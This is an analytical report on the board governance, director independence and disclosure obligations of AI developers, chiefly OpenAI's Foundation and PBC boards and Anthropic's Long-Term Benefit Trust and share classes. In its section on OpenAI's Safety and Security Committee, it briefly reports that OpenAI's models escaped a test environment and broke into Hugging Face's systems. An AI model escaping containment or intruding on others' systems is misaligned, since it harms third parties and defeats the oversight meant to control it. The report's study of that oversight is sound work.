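The statute is also less clear about investors than about individuals. When a venture capital firm sends one partner to each of two rival boards, antitrust officials treat the firm as the "person" who holds both seats, but courts have seldom ruled on this reading. The statute covers directors and officers and does not mention board observers, who cannot vote but can attend meetings, see papers and learn a rival's release date. The statute requires no public filing, so outsiders have to find interlocks by comparing lists of directors.

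### Charities

Most large American charities file a public Form 990 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. They must state how many voting directors they have and how many are independent, and report family and business relationships among their leaders. They must also say whether they have a written policy on conflicts of interest, whether directors disclose their interests annually, and whether they monitor compliance. Federal tax law does not require them to have such a policy.

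Schedule L of the form covers transactions with "interested persons", including directors, their families, and companies in which such people together hold more than 35%. Kessler's 5% is far below that level. If her AI company were a charity, it would not have to list the cooling contract, and she would still count as independent on the form. Reporting is also slow, since a charity that uses the calendar year could file its 2027 return as late as November 2028.

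California has stricter rules for charities incorporated there. No more than 49% of the directors may be "interested persons", which in California means people the charity has paid in the past year for services other than board work, and their relatives. Kessler would not be one, because the charity pays the cooling firm, not her. The state's self-dealing rule could still apply, because it covers any transaction between the charity and a business in which a director has a material financial interest. The board can protect such a deal by approving it in advance without counting that director's vote, after investigating and concluding that it could not reasonably have got better terms. Otherwise the attorney general can go to court.

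These rules apply less directly to OpenAI because its nonprofit is a Delaware corporation and the for-profit company below it holds most of OpenAI's commercial contracts. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general therefore matters more than the state's general rules for charities.

### Private companies

A private company files no proxy statement, and no stock exchange defines independence for its directors. When it raises money from investors, it often files a short notice with the SEC, Form D, which names its directors and executive officers but does not list their outside interests. It may agree by contract to give investors more information, which the investors may keep confidential. Under Delaware's section 144, informed approval by Kessler's fellow directors protects the deal, so she has a reason to tell them about the stake, but neither she nor they have to tell the public.

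| Kessler's AI company is | What the public would learn | When | Does she count as independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed, with no controlling holder | That the board considered a stake in a supplier | Spring 2028 | Yes, if the board finds the tie immaterial |
| Listed and controlled | The same, and which independence exemptions the company uses | Spring 2028 | Same test, but the company can do without an independent majority |
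| A charity | Nothing about the stake | No set date | Yes, on Form 990's definition |
| Private | Nothing | Perhaps in an S-1 or a lawsuit | By whatever definition the company chooses |

In all four cases, the public would learn more if Kessler worked for the AI company than it does when she owns part of its supplier. The disclosure rules work best for employment and large family businesses, and less well for minority stakes, which are common among technology investors.

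### Rules written for AI

Lawmakers have begun to require AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but these laws largely leave directors' own interests to general company law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they will assess and limit these risks. A company that violates its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The framework must cover internal governance, but it does not have to state what the directors own or when they recuse themselves.

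New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also focuses on safety frameworks and incident reports. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice and sending their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The code addresses boards most directly, because signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, for example to a board committee. It does not limit the financial interests that committee members may hold.

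Six companies have agreed, under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards. These commitments concern staff and auditors rather than directors. They also create a new conflict of interest, since an auditor has a reason to please the company that pays it. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider an outside checker truly independent only if the company neither pays it nor has authority over it.

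### How reviewers score the companies

Stelling, Murray and their colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk management, reviewed the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard). One researcher did the initial scoring for the governance criteria and another did the rest, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. The team published the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

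The median score was 18% overall and 20% for risk governance, where scores ranged from 7% at Cohere to 49% at Anthropic. Two criteria concerned oversight by the board or a similar body. The first was whether the board has a committee that oversees risk, and only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% on it.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
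| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 90% |

OpenAI earned its 90% because its framework describes the Safety and Security Committee and the board's power to reverse management's decisions. Naver's framework gives the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. Anthropic's board approves its safety policy and receives reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, but the framework names no risk committee. Anthropic scored 75% on the other criterion, oversight by a body outside the board, because its framework gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a right to be consulted on policy changes. Ten of the twelve companies scored zero on that criterion.

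The scores for other internal checks were also low. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. None of the twelve promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every governance criterion would score 75%, so Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies have failed to adopt good governance practices that already exist. That seems fair, since banks have long had board risk committees.

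The figures measure what a company has written in one document. Google DeepMind and Meta score worse than Naver on governance, though Alphabet and Meta publish detailed information about their boards in their proxy statements. The reviewers excluded such documents, partly to avoid favoring companies that publish a great deal. They also acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the customary document on a model's testing and limits.

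The scores also don't measure the quality of a committee. A board whose risk committee consists of the founder's friends could score 90% if its framework describes the committee's powers well. The board oversight scores exclude directors' shareholdings and outside jobs, which Items 404 and 407 cover. Readers need other sources besides the framework to judge whether OpenAI's committee is both powerful and free of conflicts.

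SaferAI, which did the review, discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third overall and second on governance. Outsiders can use the published reasoning to check whether this tie affected the result. The review is also dated, because it assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, takes a broader approach in its AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades companies in six areas, including governance and accountability, using public information and companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and Meta received a D. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the index puts Google DeepMind ahead, a difference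 they attribute to their narrow focus on written commitments. The index's overall grade also reflects safety research and model testing, so it is even less informative about who sits on the board.

In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues called on laboratories to disclose who holds each power over a model, including the power to stop it. A proper answer would name the decision owner, give the date the arrangement took effect, include a number that someone else can measure, and describe a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. If a company has never used or tested its stop, it should say so. For each important decision, a supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary naming the decision owner and stating whether anyone had objected. Objectors' names would stay private to protect junior staff.

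One laboratory could start doing this without waiting for competitors or a new law, and without revealing anything about its models' capabilities. The plan has a gap on conflicts of interest because its four required elements do not include the decision owner's financial interests, which a company could add in one line.

The proposal would still test a board's power better than a score for a written policy does. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops, because a good objection may make a stop unnecessary. By their standard, OpenAI would need to support its statement that its board may reverse a decision with a record of when the board had done so or rehearsed it, or admit that it never had.

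## What OpenAI's own documents show about its two boards

The Safety and Security Committee, which earned OpenAI its high score for board oversight, belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with its own board. In December 2026, the Foundation had eleven directors and the PBC had nine, all of whom also sat on the Foundation's board.

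| Director | Main role outside the board | Joined | On the PBC board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair of both boards) | Chief executive of Sierra, which builds customer-service chatbots | November 2023 | Yes |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | 2015; returned March 2024 | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora | 2018 | Yes |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | March 2024 | Yes |
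| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | March 2024 | Yes |
| Paul Nakasone | Former director of the National Security Agency | June 2024 | Yes |
| Zico Kolter | Professor at Carnegie Mellon University | August 2024 | No, observer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Chief executive of Global Infrastructure Partners, part of BlackRock | January 2025 | Yes |
| David Vélez | Chief executive of Nubank | July 2026 | Yes |
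| Robin Vince | Chief executive of BNY | July 2026 | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; government adviser | September 2026 | No, observer |

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published about a year after its restructuring, also counts eleven Foundation directors, two of whom are not on the PBC board. Other records support the count. Not For Private Gain named ten directors in early September 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation then added Christiano as a non-voting observer on the PBC board. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change since.

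Two directors listed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's chart *OpenAI Board of Directors* (March 2024) have since left the board. Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, resigned in November 2025. Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, took a senior job at OpenAI in 2025 and no longer has a seat. Only D'Angelo remains on the board of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023.

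### The chain of control

OpenAI originally proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, reviewed the plan because they supervise charities. In a May 2025 letter, OpenAI told California's attorney general that the nonprofit would stay in control (OpenAI, 2025).

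The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out the terms on which the state agreed not to object to OpenAI's recapitalization. Delaware announced similar terms the next day. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity".

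Under these terms, control runs from the Foundation to a model release in four steps:

1. The Foundation holds a special class of PBC shares, called Class N common stock. While it holds them, only its board can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them.
2. The PBC's directors oversee the business. On safety and security issues, the PBC's charter lets them consider only the mission, and forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests.
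3. The SSC, a committee of the Foundation's board, reviews how both organisations handle safety. A contract between the two gives it an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.
4. The SSC can require the PBC to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

If the PBC ignored an order to halt, the Foundation could try to enforce the contract or replace the PBC's directors. If replacing them requires a simple majority of the full Foundation board, six of its eleven directors would have to vote for it. All but Kolter and Christiano are also PBC directors, so at least four PBC directors would have to vote to remove their colleagues or themselves.

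The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell the company or material assets, or issue more Class N shares. It also needs approval to create other shares that carry votes on directors, except for some "Class B" stock that the memorandum does not explain. The memorandum calls the Foundation's power to appoint directors "sole" but does not describe its power to remove them that way. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) treats the removal power as non-exclusive. Someone else may therefore be able to dismiss a PBC director, though only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

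The Foundation could sell its entire 26% financial stake and still control the board, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Selling it would remove the Foundation's financial reason to favour a release. It would also come close to what Fried and Reiter worry about, since the people in charge would lose nothing if they wrecked the company.

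### The Safety and Security Committee

Kolter chairs the SSC, and Christiano joined it in September 2026. When OpenAI announced the committee's membership two years earlier, the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. If all three are still on it, a majority of the committee also sits on the PBC board. California's memorandum guarantees the committee's chair, but not its other members, access to every PBC board and committee meeting and to all the information PBC directors regularly receive.

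Christiano is unusually open about his views for a director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimates a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and 15% within three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. A director who believes this and is allowed to consider only the mission has a strong reason to delay a release, although he has only one vote on the committee.

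The committee has used its powers. According to Not For Private Gain, Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested two model delays, that its requests for more data had caused others, and that nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence of the committee's power than a charter, but outsiders don't know which models were delayed, for how long, or at what cost. If the delays lasted only a few days, we can infer little from them about what would happen when a delay would cost billions.

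In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation, but did not say whether the committee had known of earlier escapes. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff, though the PBC must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. Without staff, part-time directors depend on the company's managers to tell them what has gone wrong.

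OpenAI had also not updated its main safety policy to reflect its new structure. In September 2026 the Preparedness Framework, which describes how OpenAI decides whether a model is safe to release, still dated from April 2025. It did not mention that the SSC now belonged to the nonprofit, or the power to halt releases, which the two states had secured.

### The nonprofit-only directors

Delaware and California both required some Foundation directors to have no seat on the PBC board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. Delaware required at least two such directors, including the SSC's chair. California's requirement covered the chair and "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director".

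Whether OpenAI met California's requirement could depend on the word "current". OpenAI said a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board, which suggests that one of the existing directors would give up a PBC seat. No existing director did so, and OpenAI instead appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline. The appointment satisfies Delaware's wording as announced. It satisfies California's if "current" means a director at the time of the deadline, but not if it means a director at the time of signing. Even the Report Card accepts that the appointment met the requirement, so the stricter reading may not have many supporters.

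The new appointment helped oversight in one respect, by adding an AI safety researcher whom the existing board might otherwise have lacked. But no director had to give up a vote on the business, and two more people with duties to both organisations, Vélez and Vince, had been appointed two months earlier.

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new PBC mission, a charter change that materially weakens the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority. The list does not mention giving up the Class N shares, though that would presumably count as a change of control. Notice gives the attorney general time to object or go to court, but the memorandum gives him no veto and sets no penalty for a breach.

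### How OpenAI defines independence

The memorandum requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent. An independent director cannot be an employee or manager, and must have no relationship or interest that, "in the determination of the PBC Board", could compromise their judgement. The board therefore decides which relationships and interests disqualify a director, without the dollar limits that stock exchanges use. The memorandum sets no test of independence for the Foundation's board.

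Not For Private Gain counts six directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. They are Altman and five people who run businesses that use OpenAI's products or invest in AI data centres: Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. All six sit on the PBC board.

| If the test excludes | Independent PBC directors |
|---|---|
| Employees and managers only | 8 of 9 |
| Everyone with a tie on Not For Private Gain's list | 3 of 9: Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman |

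The second test is too strict because it treats every customer alike. A large bank that buys AI tools for its staff could change supplier, so Vince probably has little personal interest in what OpenAI charges. Taylor's company builds its product with OpenAI's models, so prices and access matter more to it. A useful disclosure would include how much each company pays OpenAI and relies on its models. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not explained which standard the PBC board applied.

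OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (Inside Philanthropy, 2026). *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) interprets the appointments of Vélez and Vince as preparation for the listing. A listing would subject OpenAI to an exchange's fixed rules, but these might not exclude anyone. If OpenAI's annual revenue were $40 billion, for example, Nasdaq's rule on business dealings would disqualify a customer's chief executive only if the customer paid OpenAI more than $2 billion.

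The Foundation appoints every PBC director, so a listed OpenAI would probably be a controlled company, and exchange rules would not require it to have a majority of independent directors. The memorandum with California would still require one. It also requires wholly independent committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations.

### Two duties in two meetings

Nine people are directors of both the Foundation and the PBC. As Foundation directors, they owe duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it is meant to benefit. As PBC directors, they must also consider stockholders' returns, except on safety and security. Ebrahim (2026) notes that the PBC's board decides how to weigh these interests.

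Suppose the Foundation wants computing time for its own research that the PBC could sell for $300 million. The nine people who sit on both boards should ask what the mission requires when they meet as Foundation directors, and weigh the mission against stockholders' losses when they meet as PBC directors. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides if the two organisations cannot agree on such support. That favours the mission in principle, but nine of that board's eleven members also have duties to the PBC, which would lose the revenue.

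A larger conflict could arise from OpenAI's reported proposal that AI companies give the US government a 5% stake. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 5% is worth about $43 billion. If the PBC issued new shares, all its owners would share the cost, including about $10 billion for the Foundation. If the Foundation gave up its own shares instead, it would lose the full $43 billion and the other investors would lose nothing. OpenAI has not said where the shares would come from. The two boards have mostly the same members, who would have a reason as PBC directors to prefer using the Foundation's shares, but as Foundation directors should insist on new ones.

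On safety decisions, both boards are supposed to consider only the mission. Since the Foundation is itself a stockholder, PBC directors may not count its financial gains either. But it can be hard to tell what counts as a safety decision, and OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security". If the PBC considered launching an AI companion that would earn $3 billion a year but might make some users dependent on it, directors would have to ignore the $3 billion if they called this a safety issue, but take it into account if they called it a product decision.

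California also requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each organization. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so a PBC employee helps teach directors when to put the nonprofit's interests ahead of the PBC's.

### The argument over shared directors

OpenAI says it shares directors between the boards to keep its business and incentives aligned with its mission, and to avoid "fragmented governance". Fragmentation is a reasonable concern, because separate boards might receive different information, give managers conflicting instructions or fight in public. Directors who know the business may also notice problems that an outside charity would miss.

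Kolter's position weakens part of that argument. He attends PBC meetings and receives its directors' papers without being a PBC director, so a Foundation director can be well informed without having duties to both organisations. The concern about conflict between the boards is harder to dismiss, although the Foundation should win a lasting dispute because it can replace the PBC's directors. Critics would say that nonprofit control is meant to let the Foundation prevail.

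The Report Card calls the overlap a "structural conflict of interest" and concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. EyesOnOpenAI, which the Economic Security Project describes as a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups, probably wrote it. The Report Card refers to a May 2026 letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as its authors' own, and Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition asked Bonta to investigate an OpenAI contract with the chip maker Cerebras.

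The Report Card's facts about the boards are correct, but the overlap alone cannot prove its conclusion that expecting OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit was "never realistic". Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen made a more testable claim to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about two delays is some evidence that it has. An example of the Foundation overruling the PBC on something expensive would be much stronger evidence.

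### The conflict policy and the tax returns

In March 2024 OpenAI announced that it had strengthened its conflict of interest policy, one of several changes after the crisis over Altman's dismissal. It did not publish the policy. The 2025 memorandum says OpenAI will have "robust" conflict policies but does not define the word or require OpenAI to publish them. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reported that the details were still undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the policy has changed since 2024, which holdings directors must declare, or when they must leave the room. The rules matter because some directors and executives have invested in companies that do business with OpenAI, according to court records.

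The Foundation's 2025 tax return contains more information about its wealth than about its directors. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares at the end of 2025. It started the year with about $14 million and made about $41 million in grants.

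The $26.8 billion probably refers to the Foundation's warrant, a right to more shares if the PBC's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The warrant gains value from very large successes, and the Foundation can lose no more on it than it is worth, so the Foundation has a financial reason to favour risky growth. The safety rule requires directors to ignore that incentive in the decisions it covers, but the incentive still applies to their other decisions.

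Even if the Foundation fully answered Form 990's questions about deals with insiders, a large gap would remain, because the return generally covers the Foundation's own dealings and not the PBC's.

Earlier returns show how OpenAI has described its mission. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the latest version dropped the word "safely". The legally binding mission is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which the restructuring left unchanged, and Delaware's announcement describes that mission as including the safe development of AI. The Report Card, however, treats the dropped word as removing safety from the mission.

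### What remains unpublished

Several documents that would settle these questions exist but were not public in September 2026. They include the contract that gives the SSC its approval right, the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority, and the agreement on staff and resources for the Foundation. OpenAI had also not confirmed who sat on the PBC's three independent committees, or whether the Foundation's board had its own lawyers. The company had not answered a reporter's request for details on how it would protect the Foundation's independence when Route Fifty published *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

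The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the first was due around the end of October 2026. The memorandum does not require the report to cover conflicts of interest or the SSC's decisions. A public S-1 would at least reveal OpenAI's reportable deals with its directors and executives.

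## What Anthropic's documents show about its trust, board and investors

Anthropic's prospectus is public, while OpenAI has so far filed for a listing only confidentially. In its S-1 of 26 October 2026, Anthropic set out who elects its directors and how many votes each kind of share carries. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, counts 33 exhibits attached to the S-1, including the agreements behind the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders' voting company.

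Anthropic priced the shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It issued about 956 million, raising $79.4 billion before costs, and existing holders sold another 24 million. The company expected the sale to close on 20 November. Its banks had 30 days to buy up to 147 million more shares, and that period was still running in early December.

Buyers of Anthropic's stock got a share of the company's profits but almost no power over it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that these buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a stockholder vote.

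### Five classes of stock

| Class | Holders | What it votes on | Economic rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, at one vote a share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose | No |
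| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of a majority of the board | No |

Four of the seven founders can decide how to use the 50.1%. If no four agree, Lichtenberg explains, the LLC must split its votes in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' share of the vote. The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the Trust's share has no end date. Anthropic left Ben Mann out of the LLC, though it told a reporter it was still fair to call him a co-founder (Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

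The founders' votes do not depend on their wealth. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. A founder who gave away 98% of those shares would keep the same say over Class F and still own about $400 million of stock. Giving Class A shares to charity does not always disperse their votes either. Among the exhibits, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote shares owned by two charities.

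Investors have grown used to shares with unequal votes. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap may only reflect the ability of founders of the most promising companies to demand more votes.

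Lichtenberg also reports that Anthropic has given about 5% of its stock to its own Public Benefit Fund. The 846.8 million Class N shares carry no votes and were worth $70 billion at the offering price. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has separated its charitable stake from the power to appoint directors, since the Trust's share gives it no claim on the company's profits.

### The directors and who chose them

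In early October 2026, Anthropic's board had seven seats, one of them vacant. loops worked out who had filled each seat, using a process of elimination for Liddell's.

| Director | Main role | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic; chairs the board | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor at the venture capital firm Spark Capital | Preferred stockholders, meaning the investors |
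| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix; lead independent director | The Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former official in the Trump White House | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug maker Novartis | The Trust |
| Vacant since May 2026 | Jay Kreps had held the seat | The Trust |

loops presumes that Kreps resigned because of a conflict of interest. His departure left the Trust's choices with three of the six occupied seats. The S-1's wording allows for this, because it promises the Trust a majority of the "authorized" members, which counts seats rather than people.

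If the board had split 3–3 in early October over whether to release a model, with the three directors chosen by the Trust opposed, Dario Amodei could have released it, because the charter then in force let the chief executive break ties. A fourth director who agreed with the Trust's choices would have given them a 4–3 majority. The chief executive cannot break a tie if he has a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own dismissal, but a tied motion would still fail unless he or his sister stayed out of the vote.

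The listing also changed the investors' position. Anthropic created their seat in 2023 so that the board would hear their views directly. The seat gave them some leverage, because certain share issues, such as new employee option plans, triggered protections against dilution unless the investors' director had approved them. Since the listing, stockholders have voted together on every seat that the Trust does not fill, and Founder LLC has 50.1% of those votes. Razavi would need the founders' support to keep her seat unless a separate agreement protects it. Her interest in the share price is at least easy to see, since her firm invests in the company for profit.

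### Independence, committees and family

Anthropic uses its exemption as a controlled company for at least one committee. According to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, it has put Daniela Amodei on the nominations and corporate governance committee, which would otherwise have to consist of independent directors. She is the chief executive's sister and one of his senior managers, and she chairs the board that supervises him. Hastings, as lead independent director, is the obvious person to lead the board when she has a conflict of interest.

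The exemption could outlast the founders. Reuters attributes the company's controlled status to the Trust's power over the board, which would continue after the Class F share lapsed.

The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Stelling and colleagues had scored Anthropic low on board risk oversight because its May 2025 safety policy named no such committee. Neither member is an AI researcher, whereas OpenAI's committee has at least two, Kolter and Christiano. Narasimhan does run a company that must regularly decide whether a product with uncertain side effects is ready for the public. The Trust, rather than the founders, appointed both men, which counts in the committee's favour.

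In January 2025 Anthropic hired Holden Karnofsky, the husband of director Daniela Amodei, to help shape its safety strategy. The company did not announce the hire, which Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported after Karnofsky updated his LinkedIn profile. Because the disclosure rule covers directors' spouses, his pay counts as a related-party transaction if it exceeds $120,000 a year. The rule does not stop a director from judging a safety plan that their spouse helped write.

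### The trustees

The Trust has five seats, four of which were occupied when Anthropic filed its S-1. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer of 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also belongs to a group of scientists advising the US government on national security, joined in October.

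Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones to one-year terms, in consultation with the company. Investors do not vote on trustees, and the trustees' pay includes no equity.

Shah is the only one of the five original trustees who remains. Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation, left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with its policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a government post. A later trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, moved from the Trust to the company. Personal ties are common among people who work on AI risk and philanthropy. Shah, for example, was once a managing director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded.

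The Trust's main power is to elect and remove directors. In its 2023 account, Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, and the Trust had four of the seven seats before that deadline. Anthropic must also notify the trustees of actions that could significantly change the company. According to loops, these include the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of most of the company's shares.

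Accounts differ on whether the trustees can stop such actions themselves. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions. Anthropic's 2023 account mentions notice but no veto, and loops presumes that the trustees would have to act through the directors they elect. If so, trustees who object to a launch would have to persuade or replace those directors before it happens, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a launch directly.

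Anthropic has said it does not expect the Trust to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expects the trustees to deal with rarer matters, such as making sure managers evaluate future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. This distinction is hard to apply because a launch may look like ordinary strategy until something goes wrong.

The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders. Little of this advice is public, though Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, closes with a commentary by the Trust. The trustees' board appointments are easier to judge. They have chosen experienced executives and a former official, none of whom works for Anthropic or one of its large investors.

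### Who can overrule the Trust

From the start, Anthropic included a way for stockholders to bypass the trustees. Its 2023 account describes the supermajority removal clause as a "failsafe" for an experimental arrangement. The required majority of stockholders was to rise as the Trust gained board seats, because by then the company would have more experience with the arrangement and the stakes would be higher. Anthropic did not give the percentages.

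Before the listing, outsiders could not tell how the clause worked. When loops searched the company's charter, they found a procedure for converting the Trust's share into ordinary stock, but it required the Trust's agreement. The power to override the trustees therefore had to come from the trust agreement, which was still private.

The founders and employees now appear able to overrule the Trust if they act together. Mowshowitz (2026) draws this conclusion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* from a close reading of the filing. The employees' votes presumably come from Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters. Rijo notes that employees lose this stock if they join a competitor. Anthropic had around 3,000 employees in May 2026, according to an organisation chart by Palazzolo in *Anthropic*.

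Public investors cannot outvote the founders on general matters, because Class A shares never carry more than 49.9% of the votes. The founders also own roughly a tenth of the company through Class A shares, so they hold at least about 55% of the general vote when they vote together.

This weakens one argument for the clause. Fried and Reiter valued it because investors could use it against reckless trustees, but if the founders must agree, it protects investors only when the founders share their view. The founders include the chief executive and the president, so people the Trust's directors are supposed to supervise hold much of the power to end that supervision.

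The founders need employees' support, which is a real check on them. But many employees also own equity, and OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive in 2023. That dispute was not openly about safety, and Anthropic's staff might behave differently in one that was.

The Trust has an advantage in short disputes. If its directors had a working majority and voted to delay a model for a month, the founders could not remove them through an ordinary vote, and the month might be over before the founders had organised the employees and changed the Trust. An override is a more serious threat if the Trust blocks a whole line of products for years.

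When the founders leave and the Class F share lapses, public investors will have far more influence over the seats that the Trust does not fill. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size with staggered three-year terms, so investors will not be able to replace all of those directors at once. Anthropic has also planned for the Trust's share passing to someone with no commitment to its mission. In that case, Reuters reports, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit.

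### Investors with money but no votes

Amazon and Google have large financial stakes but no ordinary votes, because they hold Class N stock. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares generally become Class A, which gives the buyer votes that the seller did not have. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo. The cap still allows a large financial interest, since 12% of a company worth $1.5 trillion is $180 billion.

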